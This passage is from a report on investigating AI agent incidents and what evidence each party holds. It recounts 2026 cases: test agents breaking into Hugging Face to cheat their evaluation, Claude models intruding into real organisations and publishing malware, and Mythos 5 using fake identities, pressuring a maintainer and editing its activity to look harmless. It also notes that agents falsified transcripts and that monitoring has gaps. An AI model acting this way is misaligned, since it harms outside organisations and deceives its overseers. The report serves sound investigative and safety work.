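Wiz also edited a live post to prove that it could. Moltbook's first repair left this flaw in place, and its staff fixed it about three hours after Wiz first contacted them. Another researcher had found the same flaw independently, so others may have too. So even Moltbook's own records are uncertain evidence of what an agent wrote before that fix.

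### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is unusually useful for judging outside methods because the company published it before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI.

Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims because its staff, while fighting the intrusion, recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had taken over. The company later matched those logs with its own and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its timeline, which is quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

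| Question | Hugging Face's answer on 16 July | Answer after OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What carried out the attack? | An autonomous agent system | About 700 agents in separate test runs, which coordinated through a shared message board |
| Which harness? | Apparently one built for security research | OpenAI's set-up for a cybersecurity evaluation |
| Which model? | Unknown, either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one | Mostly an unreleased OpenAI research model, with some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol |
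| Who ran it? | Unknown | OpenAI, which had not intended the attack |

Hugging Face correctly recognised an AI attack, and its guess about the harness was close. But it wrongly suggested that an attacker had either got around a model's safeguards or chosen a model without any. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards itself for the test.

Hugging Face also could not determine the number of agents. Its staff could count actions and group them into about 6,280 clusters, but neither figure is a count of agents.

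#### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the companies made the connection:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.
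4. Hugging Face reported that the same storage account, and the hostname of an OpenAI server, had appeared in its own investigation.

The companies made the match using credentials, an account and a hostname, not a technique for recognising a model's behaviour. Victims should therefore keep such details even if they don't yet know what they mean.

OpenAI had much fuller logs than Hugging Face, but Hugging Face realised first what had happened. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were using an internal package server as a message board, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to connect it to its own agents. A provider's silence is therefore weak evidence that its models have done nothing wrong.

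#### What the agents wanted

In its later timeline, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to their test. The evidence on its servers fitted this explanation, since the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain related challenges and solutions.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a somewhat different aim, suggested by the agents' written reasoning. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had access to about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. These agents had found another way to produce the answers but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to the investigators, the agents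 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the agents' motive from its servers, because an agent looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scorer might open the same files. But even the transcripts don't fully establish it, since OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. It is safer to say they wanted to cheat on the test than to name one exact motive.

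### Four intrusions found in Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

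Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An estimate based on victims' reports would have missed both.

One incident did leave a public trace: Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. Someone who examined the package could have recognised it as malware, but they would probably have needed Anthropic's records to learn that an AI agent had published it during a safety test.

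#### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that claim and said it should not have relied solely on the model's own statements.

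The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated. They restarted it from points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. If the explanation was right, clearer signs of a real system should have made it stop. In most tests its behaviour did not change meaningfully, even when it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

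Anthropic also showed the results of individual actions to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task. This test is better evidence than the model's own explanation, but it can't directly establish what the model believed during the original run.

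The reruns changed a second conclusion. In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated it as an encouraging sign that an internal research model stopped its attack after realising its target was real. When researchers restarted that model from the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. A log records what an agent did once, which may not be what it would usually do.

#### The incident the first search missed

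Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, in January 2026. Staff found it in August, when they were collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR and came across a set that the search had left out.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This search was much broader, but its result depends on how well both the scan and Claude recognised an intrusion.

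Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in these four cases, so the victims' failure to notice was not evidence that the models hid anything.

### The attack on a GitHub project

Mythos 5 did conceal its actions in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it tried to add malicious code to a public GitHub project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) quotes it telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

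People on GitHub made the most important judgement, not to trust the code, without private records. The maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. One of the agents had left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Those messages could have led an observer to suspect that AI agents were sharing a task, but not to identify AISI as their operator.

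AISI discovered the activity when a security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Its staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The transcripts also made it possible to calculate how often agents took such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Nobody watching GitHub could have calculated that rate, because the uneventful runs left no trace there. The rate also doesn't describe ordinary use, because AISI had disabled safeguards and some later agents reused accounts and instructions left by an earlier agent.

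AISI had both the instructions and the full transcripts, so it could check whether the agent had been told to behave as it did, which remained unclear in the MJ Rathbun case. AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone. But in some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the behaviour, though the agent also went out of scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

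Its report left open how far Mythos 5 believed that the people were fictional. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Like Anthropic's reruns, these experiments make it a much less convincing explanation that Mythos 5 thought nobody was real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) notes that Anthropic did its analysis independently of AISI.

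An outsider might now struggle to check the public side of this incident because AISI and GitHub removed material that the agent had left on the site. The removal protected users, but later researchers need archived copies or help from either organisation.

### When a provider needs public evidence

Providers often have to look outside their own records in influence campaigns, such as the Russian and Iranian ones that OpenAI reported on in October 2026. But if one customer asks a model for articles by five invented journalists, the provider can see that a single account requested them all, while readers see only the five names.

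The provider's logs may end with the drafts. To find out whether the customer published them, the provider has to search websites and social networks. Even if it finds them, view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Outsiders can check the provider's claims only if it publishes details such as usernames and web addresses. Without those, they have to trust that the provider matched the right articles to the right customer.

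### What providers can measure in ordinary use

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy and Perplexity's study of agent use cover everyday activity. Providers can measure what people ask agents to do, how long the agents run, and how often people approve or interrupt their actions, while a website owner can only guess at most of this.

Suppose an agent spends four hours comparing laptops on 30 websites, and its user approves two actions and interrupts it once. One shop sees only a 12-minute visit with a long pause. The pause could be the user deciding whether to approve a purchase, or a slow reply from the model. The visit could have ended because the user interrupted the agent, or because the agent found a cheaper laptop elsewhere.

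Providers' measurements have limits too. Someone who clicks "approve" 40 times may not have read any of the requests, so a high approval count is weak evidence of careful supervision. Perplexity's customers may use agents differently from people who run OpenClaw at home, so one company's figures can't be generalized to all agents.

### What only the operator's machine holds

For a self-hosted agent, the best evidence is usually on the operator's computer. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw leaves there in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They then compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to work out where else it might store data.

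Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder:

| Record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The conversation, the model's recorded reasoning, and each tool call and its result |
| Scheduled jobs and their logs | What the agent was due to do without a new message, and when it ran |
| Settings and older copies of them | Which model, channels and permissions the operator had chosen |
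| Personality and memory files | The agent's standing instructions and what it had stored about earlier events |
| Credentials | Which provider and messaging accounts the agent could use |

Suppose an agent publishes an insult at 14:00. The transcript contains no message from the operator since the previous evening, and the job log records a scheduled task starting at 13:59. This is good evidence that nobody typed an order that afternoon. The operator could still have given the order earlier, so the investigator has to check the task and the standing instructions.

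Rerunning the agent may not confirm what happened. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same input can lead a model to choose different tools and leave different files, so a different result doesn't prove that someone altered the original record. Their findings come from one version of OpenClaw on Linux, and a later version may store its records elsewhere. They released a tool that extracts the files automatically, which would make the work easier to repeat on new versions.

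The operator could have edited the folder, so an investigator should compare it with records the operator doesn't control, such as the times of public posts or the provider's logs.

### Where the logs run out

Provider logs can be incomplete even when the provider is honest. An operator can divide an agent's work between companies, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did. Chocron and colleagues cite another case, in which one person used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI may each have had only part of the conversation. If an agent runs entirely on a local model, there is no provider log.

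A provider also sees only what the harness sends it. Its log may record a request to delete a file, but not whether the file was deleted, unless the harness sends back the result. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, but Hugging Face was better able to determine which customer data the agents had reached.

Logs of the agents' own actions can also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity in the period they studied. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts, which is a reason to compare even a provider's records with an independent source.

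Having a log doesn't mean anyone has read it properly. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and Anthropic's first search missed an entire incident. Wijk and colleagues had so much text that they relied on AI agents to read most of it. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

Companies choose much of what the public sees. Anthropic initially planned to release one of the transcripts from its first three incidents and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the published transcript is typical. Published incidents are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because the company that searches hardest and discloses most may look the worst.

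### Which record answers which question

| Question | Public traces | Platform records | Provider logs | Operator's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is software operating the account? | Often clear from speed or behaviour | Login and request data can help | Clear for the calls the provider served | Usually clear |
| Which harness? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, from its instructions and tools | Yes, from the installed software |
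| Which model? | A declared name or a statistical match | Usually only a declared name | Yes, for the provider's own models | The model the operator selected |
| Did someone order the action? | Rarely | Rarely | Often, if one provider received the whole conversation | The best evidence, if the files are genuine |
| Who runs the agent? | Rarely more than a lead | The account holder's details | The customer account | The accounts and files on the machine |
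| How many agents are there? | A minimum | Registrations and activity on one platform | Sessions with one provider | Agents in one installation |
| What happened as a result? | Effects that people can see | Effects on that platform | Only what the harness reported back | Results the agent received |
| Why did the agent do it? | Speculation | Speculation | Written reasoning, which may mislead | The same reasoning, if the harness saved it |

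These sources are most useful together. If a post appears at 14:03:12 and a provider's logs show a session that produced the same text at 14:03:08, the match is strong. The operator's transcript could then show whether a person had asked for the post. Observers should check that the clocks agree before treating a difference of a few seconds as meaningful.

### Getting access and judging the terms

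A company can invite outsiders to investigate an incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about missing data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. The additional data led them to revise and expand their findings considerably.

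OpenAI set the period the investigation covered. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions that METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their access and say whether the cuts had affected anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

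The investigators also acknowledged that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but findings that another party can check, such as the dates Hugging Face recorded independently, deserve more weight.

Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access lets METR look for similar behaviour beyond the cases Anthropic selected. The agreement was useful before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing the transcripts.

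Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought in embedded assessors, who work inside the companies. They can see how staff handle problems as they arise, which an investigator who arrives weeks later has to reconstruct. To judge an assessor's report, a reader needs to know who chose the records, whether the company could delay or cut the findings, and what happens if the assessor and the company disagree.

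#### Access through European law

Governments can require access that companies might not offer. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But an academic who wants to check a suspicious account can't use these powers to request a customer's prompts.

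The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a more direct route to platform records. A researcher can apply through a national regulator for non-public data from a very large platform or search engine, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be secure.

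This could help researchers study whether AI agents coordinate on a major social network. For example, the platform might supply login patterns for accounts the researchers had already grouped from public posts. It would be much less useful for studying Moltbook, which was far below the size threshold, or an agent that attacks a small company's website. The platform also may not know which model an agent uses, so researchers could still need a provider's cooperation.

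### Checking outside findings without exposing users

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during tests, which made the transcripts unusually easy to share in one respect. The transcripts contained data stolen from outside organisations, but they did not record customers' private conversations about their health or marriages. Access to them is therefore a limited precedent for opening the logs of ordinary users.

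Moltbook's database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to other services. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. Publishing the database would have let researchers check many claims about Moltbook, but public interest in the forum did not justify exposing owners' email addresses and working passwords for other people's accounts.

Researchers can often learn what they need from totals. Suppose a team labels 400 public posts as "ordered by a person" or "not ordered" and gives a sealed copy of its labels to an independent assessor. A provider searches its logs and finds matching sessions for 250 of the posts. The team had labelled 100 of these "not ordered", and 70 of those 100 came from sessions in which no person had requested or approved the post. The team could learn that its precision for that label was 70% among the matched posts without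 seeing any prompts or customer names.

The assessor should read a random sample of the matched sessions, because otherwise the provider could make errors or flatter its own products unnoticed. Afterwards, the provider should delete the links between posts and customers and withhold totals for very small groups. The report must also mention the 150 posts the provider could not match. Some may have come from other companies' models or from models run locally, and the method might work much better or worse on those.
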